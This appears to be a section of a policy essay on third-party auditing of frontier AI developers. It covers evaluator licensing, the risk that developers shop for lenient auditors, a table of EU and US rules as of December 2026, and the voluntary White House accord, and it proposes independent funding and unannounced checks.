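Several American laws and bills would have governments license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Licensing can exclude evaluators who lack the skills or have obvious conflicts of interest, and the threat of losing a licence gives the others a reason to be careful. But developers who can choose among licensed evaluators can still choose the most lenient one.

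Past experience gives little reason to rely on licences alone. Gujarat's auditors were certified, could serve one factory only for a limited time and could lose their right to work, yet many reported false readings. Credit rating agencies also had official status before 2008. A licence should therefore reduce the discount only slightly unless the licensing body also checks the evaluators' work or controls who hires them.

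*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an auditor has to take on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole, not just one of its systems. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

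At a higher level, the company can hide less from the auditor, which is a good reason to discount the report less. But an auditor that sees everything could still have its own reasons to play down what it finds. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They want alternatives to payment by the audited company "urgently explored". Some of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which might get more work if companies took this advice, but the limits on hiring and contracts would also restrict those organisations.

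Better rules on independence can remove a reason to distrust an auditor, but even a fully independent auditor may not be able to say how a model will behave in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test.

### What the rules require

People disagree about whether any law yet requires outside evaluation, partly because "evaluation" can mean testing a model or only checking that the company followed its own procedures. The table shows the main rules as of early December 2026.

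| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use, for companies that choose to sign | Independent outside evaluators must test models in specified situations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Verification organisations need state approval by 2028, but developers don't have to use them |
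| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 | Licensed organisations would assess very large developers every six months |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Companies promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

Illinois comes closest to a legal requirement. The text that Charnock and colleagues quote requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with a section of the law. Under that section, a developer must publish, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. On this wording, a company that met the section's requirements might pass the audit without any outsider testing its models. Kalkar and colleagues describe the audits more broadly, as covering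 catastrophic risk assessments, which could suggest that outsiders will test the models.

The auditor must be competent and financially independent of AI developers, which should rule out a firm that does a lot of consulting for the company it audits. But the law requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, so the developer apparently chooses it. If so, the developer can still look for a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories could.

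The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, as Dave and colleagues note, but that doesn't mean outsiders must do it. The requirement for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Koivula and Tlaie add that the Code sets out the situations in which this requirement applies, so it doesn't cover every company or every model.

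California's laws don't require anyone to hire an evaluator. Under SB 813, organisations that want state approval must show expertise, independence and documented methods, which may help a developer or its customers choose an evaluator. Connecticut has gone a little further with a pilot scheme for up to five verification organisations. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies a reason to seek verification, but also to choose whichever organisation is easiest to satisfy.

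The FRONTIER AI Act would require more frequent assessments than Illinois does and put the US Department of Commerce in charge of licensing, but Congress would have to pass it first. A separate federal draft from June 2026 would override some state AI laws and, depending on its final wording, might prevent the Illinois audits from ever beginning.

Outside assessment is also uncommon in the rules of smaller AI powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions relied on self-assessment and only 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, though some offered a choice. The independent checks were mostly in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators already knew how to use outside assessors.

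### The White House accord

In the United States, a voluntary promise will take effect well before any of the mandatory audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026. According to NPR, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they have agreed to hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors first.

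An outside auditor may still find things that a company's own staff missed. But a company that voluntarily promises to hire one is in much the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old system, except that the factories had to use certified auditors and could lose their electricity for breaking the rules. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the accord as self-regulation and argue that companies should neither choose their evaluators nor be able to influence the outcome.

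Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping some control over timing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. A company knows when a model is ready to test, and an assessment of an early version may soon be out of date. These are reasons to let the company schedule the main evaluation, but they don't justify letting it control every visit. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, and the college staff returned unannounced. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option for AI too.

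The six companies could make their auditors' reports more credible without waiting for a law. They could pay into a fund that somebody else runs, let the fund choose the auditor, and have a second team repeat a random part of the work without warning. If a company did all this, readers should discount its auditor's findings much less than if it had only announced the auditor's name.
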